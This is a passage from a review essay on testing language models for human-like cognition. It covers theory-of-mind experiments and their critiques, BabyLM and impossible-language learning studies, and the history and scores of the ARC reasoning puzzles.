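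The comparison with six-year-olds is also uneven, because Kosinski took the children's averages from an analysis of 178 studies of false-belief tasks that did not use his 16-question rule. Psychologists have found that children between four and six make errors on true-belief stories too, so six-year-olds might have scored well below 75% on his version of the test.

### The transparent bag

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, answered the first version within the month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed details of the popcorn and cat stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 usually still answered as if the character did.

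| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability it gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it contains popcorn | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 87% |
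| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

GPT-3.5 was less consistent than it appears in the table. When the transparent-bag story went on to say that Sam was delighted to find the bag, the model gave "popcorn" a 58% probability as the thing she loves eating. Ullman at first reported a mistake here too, but later traced it to an extra space in his prompt. If one space can reverse an answer, a single story is weak evidence of whether a model understands false beliefs.

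Ullman argued that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. In his example, a machine that answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 but cannot do 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy answers, and it would be silly to credit it with knowing 99% of multiplication. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures are not enough to estimate how often a model fails. He added that GPT-3.5 might simply not understand transparency, as a child may fail an intelligence test because she does not know the word "regatta".

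Ullman had chosen not to build a large benchmark because developers could train on it. That worry is reasonable, but it does not resolve Kosinski's point about failure rates, because a researcher can keep a large set of stories private.

The multiplication argument works because anyone who knows the method can do the harder sum. Ullman assumed that people would likewise have no trouble with the altered stories. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this with 757 people, who failed half of the variants. The human failure rate greatly affects how strongly a failure counts as evidence that a system doesn't track beliefs. Suppose a researcher thinks a system is equally likely to track beliefs or use a shortcut, and that systems using the shortcut fail an altered story 90% of the time. If systems that track beliefs fail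 it only 5% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that this system tracks beliefs from 50% to about 5%. If systems that track beliefs fail it half the time, as people might, the probability falls only to 36%.

Some of the human errors may be caused by the stories themselves. The story about Mark ends with the statement that neither man knows what happened in the room while he was away, so a reader may reasonably suspect that somebody moved the cat again after Mark left.

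People also make errors on these variants, but Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models did significantly worse. Ullman's earlier argument therefore survives in a weaker form, in which failing an altered story counts against a model to the extent that people pass the same story.

### From seeing to knowing

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested whether the failures were isolated. They used a wide set of theory-of-mind tests, including systematic versions of Ullman's changes. In one story, a new engineer finds a hard drive labelled "video files", and her boss tells her it contains audio. Models often handled the standard stories but failed the altered ones, and the researchers concluded that shallow heuristics could explain the successes.

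On the stories with transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 18.8%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were probably following a consistent wrong rule, as models had on HANS. The rule may have been that characters believe a container's label.

It was still unclear which part of the story the models were getting wrong. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the missing step by adding one inference at a time. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues ran each of 14 stories 20 times.

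| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Stating that anyone could see inside made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion about transparency. The story's extra length and the greater distance between its ending and the label do not fully explain GPT-4's improvement either, because a sentence about recognising the label, almost identical to the one about recognising the contents, raised the score only to 27%. GPT-4 seems not to have inferred that someone who looks at something will know what it is.

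Pi and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was doing more than matching familiar stories, because the sentences they added did not make the stories more like the standard ones. But the most successful added sentence nearly gives away the answer. A character who recognises ice cream knows that it is ice cream, so the model only had to connect that knowledge to her delight.

The result also makes it harder to blame the failures on an auxiliary task demand. Knowing what "transparent" means might be such a demand, but Pi and colleagues accept that working out what a person knows from what she sees is part of having a theory of mind.

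### Jill's new curtains

A model can also fail a question about beliefs even after drawing the right inference. Besides altering the false-belief stories, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to 250 people, about 50 per test. They gave each test to each model in 15 separate chats and wrote new items to guard against memorisation. With the follow-up experiments, the study included 1,907 people.

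The hinting test measures understanding of indirect remarks, such as "It's a bit hot in here" from a friend near a closed window. Characters in the strange stories say things for complicated reasons, such as to misdirect someone. In the faux pas test, a character says something hurtful without realising it.

| Test | GPT-4 compared with people | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | about equal | about equal | about equal |
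| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hinting | better | about equal | worse |
| Strange stories | better | about equal | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | worse | better |

Almost all the people and models got the standard false-belief stories right, so this test could no longer rank them. Strachan and colleagues add that these stories may be easier for a model than for a person. A child who knows that the cat is in the box has to set that knowledge aside to predict what John will do. A language model has no body or viewpoint in the room, so it may have nothing comparable to suppress. If so, a model could match a six-year-old's score without overcoming the same difficulty.

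The faux pas results were odd because the model that was weakest overall outperformed people, while the strongest did not. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and only "no" is scored as correct. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models claimed that the speaker knew.

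Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might generate the right interpretation but be unable to rank it above others. Or they might rank it as the most likely and still not commit to it. To distinguish these, the researchers changed the question to whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. With this wording, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, and GPT-3.5 improved greatly.

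The researchers noticed a flaw in their new question. The right answer was always "didn't know", so a model could get a perfect score by always giving that answer. They therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. The speaker's remark implied that she didn't know in one version, implied that she did in another, and gave no hint in the third. They gave these stories to 900 people and to the models.

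GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction in both cases, as people's did. LLaMA2 was more likely to answer "didn't know" after a faux pas, but its answers did not differ between remarks that implied knowledge and remarks that implied nothing. It also answered in every version that somebody had said something offensive. Its apparently superhuman score on the original test probably came from a bias towards attributing ignorance.

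Here too, GPT-4 sometimes did not commit to an answer. When the remark implied that the speaker knew, it answered "unsure" 17 times out of 90, whereas none of the 298 human answers was "unsure". Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against false statements made its answers overcautious. They could not test this, because outsiders cannot inspect or retrain GPT-4.

GPT-4's original answer is also defensible. The story does not reveal whether Lisa knew about the curtains, and a careful witness in court might give the same answer. The scoring key gives credit for a sensible guess, which people need to make in conversation, but guessing well is not the only sign of understanding. Language models are not always cautious, either. The models that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite answered confidently about news sources when people held back.

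### The same answers or the same computation

By 2025 researchers had produced many successes and many failures, and they did not agree on what the capacity was. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having a theory of mind". Suppose that people observe an action *A* and infer a mental state *M* by some computation *f*, while a model infers *M*′ from the same action by a computation *f*′. One can then ask two questions:

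- Does *M*′ = *M*? In other words, does the model give the same answers as people?
- Does *f*′ = *f*? In other words, does it reach them in the same way?

Kosinski's scores are mainly evidence about whether models give the same answers as people. Ullman altered the stories to test whether models compute those answers in the same way. Both sets of results can be right, because a model could match people on the standard stories and still compute the answers differently. Hu and colleagues describe a robot programmed to raise an arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether animals recognise themselves, but nobody would have to conclude that the robot recognises itself or that the test is useless for animals.

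Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, we must either credit them with theory of mind or doubt the tests we use on children. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for children but not for models, given what else we know about each. A child has read or heard far less text than a model, and we have independent reasons to think her mind works like other human minds. In Duhem's terms, the test depends on an auxiliary assumption that holds for children but may not hold for models.

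Hu and colleagues prefer the second question, but it is hard to answer while psychologists disagree about *f*. One proposal is that people have a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and run it backwards with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*M* | *A*) ∝ *P*(*A* | *M*) × *P*(*M*)

Some researchers think that people infer a mental state from an action by considering how likely the state was to produce the action and how likely the state was beforehand. If Sally goes to the table for her sandwich, the belief that it is there explains this better than the belief that it is under the couch. Others think that people imagine themselves in Sally's place, or associate visible features directly with mental states. If people sometimes rely on such associations, a model that does the same might be more humanlike than its critics suppose.

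Researchers can still test particular proposals. With the AGENT benchmark, they train a system on scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge, then test it on scenes where the character can go through a hole in a barrier. A system that has learned the principle of saving effort should handle the new scenes. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) likewise ask researchers to rule out associative learning and use several kinds of evidence, as those who study animals do.

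Repeated testing of a company's model can also mislead, because the developer may train the model on each published failure. The model then improves on those items but still solves them the same way. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend using models that anyone can download, because nobody can quietly change them after a test appears.

Language models can also serve as a control in studies of people. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the idea with a false-belief experiment by Sean Trott and colleagues. If word probabilities from a language model fully predicted how people answer, experience of language could in principle be enough to produce a theory of mind, much as Kosinski suggests. If people's answers also depend on what the character knows in a way the probabilities do not predict, something else must contribute. According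 to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 struggled to match or explain the human answers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examines the same question with 41 downloadable models.

### Beliefs inside the model

Downloadable models also let researchers look for *f*′ directly. In 2023 Mohsen Jamali and colleagues gave language models stories designed for experiments that recorded single neurons in people. They reported that the models' activations carried information about whether a belief was true or false. As with any probe, this does not show that the models used the information.

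In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to read a character's belief from language models' activations, separately from what was actually true. When they altered the activations along the directions the probes had found, the models' performance on belief questions changed greatly. This suggests that the answers depend on these representations, but it does not show how a model reaches them.

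Nikhil Prakash and colleagues tried to work out those steps in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, for example by filling a container, and may not know what the other has done. By swapping activations between runs on different stories, they found a procedure of roughly this kind:

1. The model marks each character, object and state according to its order in the story, and stores the marks together.
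2. When a question names a character and an object, the model uses their marks to find the mark of the matching state.
3. It follows that mark back to the word for the state and gives it as the answer.
4. If the story specifies that one character can see the other, the model uses an additional mark to add what the second character did to the first one's beliefs.

This method keeps separate records for separate characters, so it is more flexible than assuming that characters are always wrong. Its reliance on records is weak grounds for denying that it amounts to understanding a mind, since people must also keep track of who saw what, and nobody has shown that they track beliefs without such records. The more serious limit is that these stories state who can see whom. With the transparent containers, GPT-4 had trouble working out what a character knew from what she could see.

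### Acting on what others believe

In most of these tests, the model answers questions about a story in which it plays no part. The position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, by Matthew Riemer and colleagues, argues that this is not enough. It distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to them. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, a model might predict "rock" every time and still not play paper. The paper reports that many openly available models predicted their partners' behaviour well but adapted poorly, even to partners with very simple habits.

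With people, we seldom need to distinguish between predicting a move and using the prediction, because someone who expects rock will play paper if she wants to win. If the question is whether a model represents beliefs, its failure to use a correct prediction can fairly be called a planning problem. But the failure would still matter to anyone relying on the model to negotiate or teach. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found the same gap in GPT-4, which could track characters' beliefs but struggled to turn them into suitable actions.

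A test that aims to separate planning from understanding others needs a control that requires only planning. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) includes one in MindGames, a game where the player has to persuade someone to change their choice. People did better than OpenAI's o1-preview when players first had to find out what the other party knew and wanted, but o1-preview did better when the game supplied that information at the start. The model could therefore plan in this game once it had the information, and its weakness may have been a failure to ask for it.

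*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan actions that lead others to form a particular belief. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses Schelling points, which are choices people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to make the same one. Models can take shortcuts in interactive tests too. For example, a program can beat a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock by counting past moves, without representing anything the player believes. A good result in a game therefore requires a check on how the model achieved it, which is the subject of *Beyond Successful Play* (2026).

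The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-3.5 that Pi and colleagues were using before they could run their follow-up experiments. Even in 2026, Street, Siy and colleagues published results for GPT-4 and other models of its generation, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They tested the models on nested beliefs, such as what I think that you believe that she knows. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall and better than them at six levels of nesting. Adults may fail at that depth because they lose track of the sentence, while a model has access to the full text as it answers. A test that gave people unlimited time and a way to draw the nesting would show how much of GPT-4's advantage came from memory.

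## 2023–2026: testing whether language models learn language as people do

A language model can do well on a grammar test without having learned grammar the way people do, so researchers have to compare the learning itself. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker named three differences between GPT-3 and a child. First, GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get fairly good at language in three years. Second, GPT-3 had no people or surroundings to help it make sense of the words. Children need that help, since hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. Third, the output of a partly trained GPT doesn't resemble baby talk.

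### Training on ten million words

The easiest difference to remove between language models and children is the amount of language they learn from. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child receives. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million, both from a fixed collection modelled on children's input. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) equates 10 million words with the language a child receives in the first two to five years of life. By Pinker's figure, GPT-3 had 50,000 times as much.

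Models trained on little text can test an old argument for innate grammar. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, children hear too little evidence to work out some rules of their language, so they must start with knowledge that narrows the options. For example, English speakers reject "What did you hear the rumour that Mary bought?", though hardly anyone has told them it is wrong. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports a test of such rules on networks that had seen no direct evidence for them. Transformers, the kind of network behind GPT, preferred the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair more often than chance after training on only 10 million words. An older kind of network could not handle every rule, and a program that only counts short word sequences did poorly overall even with 100 million words.

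The counting program's failure means that neighbouring words alone are not enough to answer correctly. The transformers' success weakens the claim that nobody could learn these rules without innate grammar. But scoring above chance is far from an adult's reliable judgement, and the transformers did worse on some rules, including the one that the rumour sentence breaks.

### Surroundings and the order of learning

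BabyLM's third track limits only the amount of text and lets entrants add other kinds of data, which could include pictures or sound. These would supply some of the surroundings that GPT-3 lacked. But Pinker's point was that children do not learn to speak from television, which also supplies pictures and sound. To test the social part of his claim, researchers would have to give a model a partner who responds to what it says.

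To compare the order of learning, a researcher can save copies of a model during training, note when each word or construction first appears reliably, and check whether children acquire them in the same order. Agreement would be weak evidence if it only meant that both learn common things first, since almost any learner does that. The informative cases are those where frequency predicts the wrong order for children. Children hear *the* constantly but say *ball* long before it, whereas a learner driven by frequency would say *the* first.

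Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend the use of language models in linguistics against some two dozen commentaries. They do not insist that models and children learn along the same path, and they say that both the path of learning and social interaction need more study. Pinker's second and third differences therefore remain largely unanswered.

### Chomsky's prediction

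A more specific test came from the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children have an innate universal grammar that restricts which languages they can learn. In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Pinker and Prince had complained in 1988 that the past-tense network could learn to reverse words as easily as it learned English. The 2023 article linked to a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers on an older kind of network. They defend the claim in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025).

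Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by rewriting the BabyLM text according to rules that no human language uses. One of their languages, WordHop, works like this:

1. Take "He cleans his very messy bookshelf."
2. Remove the verb's ending, which leaves "He clean his very messy bookshelf."
3. Count four words after the verb: *his*, *very*, *messy*, *bookshelf*.
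4. Insert a marker there, S for singular or P for plural: "He clean his very messy bookshelf S."

In the control language, NoHop, the marker comes straight after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." Other languages reversed all or part of each sentence, or shuffled it. Some shuffles were random, while others followed a fixed rule, such as one order for all five-token sentences and another for all six-token ones.

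Kallini and her colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each language, five times with different random starting weights. At intervals they measured its perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity comes from surprisal, which is high when the model gave a token a low probability:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

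In each group, the unaltered or nearly unaltered English had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by the shuffles that depended on sentence length. Reversed sentences came much closer to English, and WordHop hardly differed from NoHop. A single marker has little effect on the average for a whole sentence, so the researchers also measured the surprisal of the marker itself. GPT-2 learned the counting rule in WordHop, but it predicted the marker better in NoHop.

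Kallini and colleagues attribute the differences to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. They think local patterns are easier for GPT-2 to learn because it predicts each token from the ones before it. People also process speech as it arrives, so they may likewise favor local patterns without having an innate grammar.

### Which languages are hard for any learner

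Not every difference in perplexity reveals something about the learner. A reversible rule *f*, such as writing each sentence backwards, pairs every English sentence *s* with exactly one sentence of the new language. A perfect learner would give both the same probability,

*P*(*f*(*s*)) in the new language = *P*(*s*) in English,

and would have the same perplexity on both languages. If a model does worse on the backwards text, the cause lies in the model or its training. Random shuffling is different because it destroys information. Ten different words have 10! possible orders, so a random order can add up to log₂ 10!, or about 21.8 bits, to the surprisal of the sentence. Spread over ten words, this would multiply even a perfect learner's perplexity by as much as 4.5.

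Bowers and Mitchell point out that the randomly shuffled language is therefore no evidence against Chomsky. They also dismiss the shuffles that depend on sentence length, because a learner faces a separate arbitrary order for every length. They add that GPT-2 learned several of the other languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who helped run the experiment, reply that every impossible language was harder for GPT-2 to learn. Both descriptions fit the results, because some of the differences were small.

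### Counting words and following phrases

The linguist Tim Hunter made a more specific objection in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024). According to Hunter, linguists claim that when related words are separated, human languages connect them by phrase structure and never by counting. They don't claim that people prefer markers next to the verb.

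English questions are the standard example. Moving the third word to the front turns "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" But "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" becomes "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?", which moves the eighth word, the second *will*. The speaker has to recognise that "the dog that will chase the cat" is one phrase and move the *will* that follows it, rather than always moving the third word or the first *will*.

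WordHop and NoHop differ in whether the learner has to count, but also in whether the marker is next to the verb. GPT-2 might simply dislike distance. Hunter proposed a third language, in which the marker comes after the verb's object:

| Language | Example | Rule for the marker |
|---|---|---|
| NoHop | He clean S it with a big red broom | Next to the verb |
| WordHop | He clean it with a big S red broom | Four words later |
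| Hunter's proposal | He clean it S with a big red broom | After the object |

In "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", the object has four words, so WordHop and Hunter's language put the marker in the same place. In the broom sentence, they put it in different places. If GPT-2 learned Hunter's language more easily than WordHop when the average distance between verb and marker was similar, it would be learning rules based on phrases more easily than rules based on counting, as people do. Hunter acknowledges practical problems, since a program would have to find the object reliably in millions of words of text and researchers would have to leave out sentences without one. He does not predict how the models would do.

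### Other languages, other results

Kallini and her colleagues used only English. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same sentences in 12 languages, and on reversed and shuffled versions of each. In 11 of the languages, the natural version had a lower perplexity than every altered version throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring words gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant. Perplexity did not separate natural from altered text across languages, however. English shuffled in groups of three had a lower perplexity than natural Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

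In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a contrary result. They applied six rules to nine languages, and GPT-2 learned the natural version more easily in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They seem to have trained only one model on each of their 81 datasets, since they report about an hour per model and 81 hours in all. Corkery's 20 past-tense networks had shown how much a result can depend on random starting weights.

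The results also varied with the rule used to alter the sentences. GPT-2 preferred the natural version in eight of nine languages when the rule swapped neighbouring words throughout the sentence, but in only two of nine when it reversed whole sentences. Reversal keeps neighbouring words next to each other, so a bias towards locality gives a learner little reason to prefer the natural version. It also keeps phrases intact, so it is a poor test of a model's sensitivity to phrase structure.

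Results for reversed text vary widely between studies. Yang and colleagues found backwards text harder for models to learn, while Ziv and colleagues found it easier in most languages. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's final prediction error on one dataset was more than twice as high for backwards text as for natural text, again with one run per condition. Ziv and colleagues accept that their tokens and training settings may explain why their results differ from earlier work. They argue, reasonably, that a measure of how natural a language is for a model should not give the opposite result when the settings change.

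Some researchers have tested models on languages closer to real ones, where the differences are subtler. Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, usually have prepositions ("in the house"), while those that put it after the object, like Japanese, usually have the equivalent of "the house in". In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025), Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues broke five such correlations one at a time, in both English and Japanese. Models often learned the altered languages more slowly but eventually did about as well on some measures. The program that rewrote the sentences made mistakes, which could explain some of the delay.

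Yang and colleagues tested language models on noun phrases in orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity was lower than for the natural text, apparently because the altered text followed one strict order and real speakers do not. English normally puts the number before the adjective, for example, but people also say "a beautiful five days". English with its usual order strictly enforced also had lower perplexity than natural English, so perplexity was partly measuring regularity.

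They therefore added a second test, in which a model trained on natural text and a model trained on altered text each chose between natural and altered versions of new sentences. For the two orders that no language uses, the model trained on natural text picked its own order more reliably than the other model picked its own, in all four languages tested.

### Larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. The table gives the percentage by which perplexity was higher on each impossible language than on its control.

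| Impossible language | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |

For the first three languages, the gap shrank towards what Chomsky predicted. It did not shrink for random shuffles within either family of larger models, which makes sense because no learner can predict a random order. But Jia and colleagues used large models already trained on English and trained them further on the altered text. Similarly, an adult who picks up Pig Latin in an afternoon doesn't show that a baby could learn it as a first language. Testing Chomsky's claim about learning would require training models of this size on the impossible languages from the start.

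Other researchers are changing the learner's design. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) note that many language models have in effect a perfect memory for long stretches of text, and suggest that a weaker memory might make them more like people. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) report some support for this idea in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*. They tested models with a stack, a memory suited to phrases within phrases, on a rare construction in which the links between related words cross. The models struggled, but those with limited memory generalised better.

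### What would count against each side

Kallini and colleagues took a risk in 2024 by writing that if models learned the impossible languages as well as natural ones, the result would support Chomsky's claim for that kind of model. Futrell and Mahowald now say that a model can be informative about people even if it learns impossible languages. They cite a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

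That experiment complicates the argument for both sides. If people can learn impossible rules too, a model's success with them does not make it unlike people. But Musso's volunteers were adults who already had a language, and they seem to have learned the two kinds of rule by different means. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that the brain's language networks become progressively less active when people process impossible structures. Kallini and colleagues had looked for a similar difference in GPT-2 by swapping activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and found that it handled the marker the same way in WordHop and NoHop. This seems to differ from what happens in people, but each GPT-2 had learned only one language and had no separate language system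 to bypass. Training one model on both kinds of rule would make the comparison fairer.

Bowers and Mitchell hold that if language models learn some impossible languages, they are falsified as models of human learning. They give failures no weight, because every learning method must do badly on some kinds of data. Very little could therefore change their minds, though it ought to count if a model failed on a language no more complex than English because of a rule people also find unnatural. Hunter's comparison could supply such a case. Ziv and colleagues commit themselves further, writing that if models did separate possible from impossible languages, it would be evidence against strong innate biases. Futrell and Mahowald name a result that would favour their opponents, writing that it would be "a striking victory for generativism" if models had learned the formal structures that Chomsky's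 school describes.

If a model learned language from 10 million words and in the same order as a child, it would refute the claim that such learning is impossible without an innate grammar. It would be weaker evidence that children learn the way the model does, because two systems can do the same job by different means. The linguist Philip Resnik gives the example of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from a shark. Researchers would learn most about people from a model if it led to a prediction they could test on people. For instance, if limited memory makes a model favour local rules, people with shorter memory spans should have more trouble with rules that connect distant words, which an experimenter could measure.

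## 2024–2026: the ARC puzzles and why they were replaced twice

The BabyLM Challenge limits how much text a model may learn from, because a comparison with children means little if the model has had thousands of times more practice. François Chollet, then at Google, had already made practice part of the definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can reach any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, so her skill shows that she can learn difficult things, whereas a chess program's skill may be evidence only of its programmers' intelligence.

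Chollet used this to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts each time a machine masters something new. In his view no single skill could have shown that a machine was intelligent, because intelligence lies in acquiring skills. He defined it as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of learning them, his formula is roughly

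intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's experience has prepared it for. If two systems reach the same skill after the same experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent. Chollet conceded that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, so he recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the theory, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

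### The most common shape

To put the definition into practice, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles on grids of coloured squares. For each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of grids, has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. The solver must choose the size of the answer grid and the colour of every square, and only an exact match counts.

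In one of Chollet's puzzles, the rule is to pick out the object that appears most often. A simplified version might go like this:

1. The first input contains two crosses, a square and an L, with a cross in the top left corner. The output is a single cross.
2. At least three rules fit so far. The answer could be the most common shape, the largest shape or the shape in the corner.
3. The second input contains three Ls and two crosses, again with a cross in the corner. The output is an L. The cross is larger than the L, so only the first rule survives.
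4. The test input contains one L, two crosses and three squares. The solver draws a grid just big enough for one square.

The main features of ARC follow from the theory:

| Feature | Reason |
|---|---|
| About three examples per puzzle | Every solver gets the same small amount of experience |
| A new rule for each puzzle, with 200 puzzles kept secret | Neither the system nor its developer can prepare the answers |
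| Only basic concepts, with no language or facts about the world | People and machines can start with similar knowledge |
| Puzzles written mostly by hand | Nobody can solve them all by working out one program that generated them |

The basic concepts come from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge. They include objects that hold together and persist, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment. Psychologists dispute whether people are born with these concepts, but adults have them.

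Chollet also listed ARC's weaknesses. He had not shown that a high score predicts success at anything else. The puzzles might also overlap enough to allow a shortcut, and he hoped public contests would expose any that existed. He thought marking each answer right or wrong was too crude, and suggested letting solvers ask for new examples and measuring how much feedback they needed.

### From 20% to 87.5%, and a harder set

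The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the secret puzzles by searching for programs that fitted the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, but the best score rose only to about 34%. That year ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, offered $600,000 for a score above 85%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) counts more than 1,430 teams in the contest, and the best team scored 55.5%.

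Soon after the contest, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to write out long working before it answers, scored 87.5% on a separate set of 100 puzzles. Each puzzle cost close to $5,000 in computing, far more than the contest allowed. Chollet's formula does not penalize this expense because it measures experience rather than computation, although he had mentioned that one could add a penalty for computation.

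In March 2025 ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and the original became ARC-AGI-1. The format stayed the same, but the new puzzles more often required solvers to combine rules, for example by finding the most common shape and then recolouring it according to a key elsewhere in the grid. ARC Prize (2025) wanted puzzles that remained fairly easy for people but exposed gaps in models' abilities that "scaling up" alone would not close. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts. On average about 75% of the people who tried a puzzle solved it, so a typical person would not score 100%.

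| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Language models without reasoning | 0% |
| March 2025 | Best public reasoning models | about 3% |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of the annual contest | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% |
| Mid-2026 | Best systems | over 90% |

ARC Prize limits the computing power of contest entries, so NVARC's score is not directly comparable with those of the commercial systems. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a very different program, AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs using hand-written detectors for core-knowledge concepts. With this built-in knowledge, it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. On Chollet's theory, AlexNot deserves less credit than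 a system that reached the same score without those detectors, but the score alone does not distinguish the two.

### Right grids from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues checked whether models that solved such puzzles had found the rules the puzzle designers intended. As she explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, they used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles, each about one basic concept, such as inside and outside. They asked people and three reasoning models, including o3, to state the rule as well as draw the answer.

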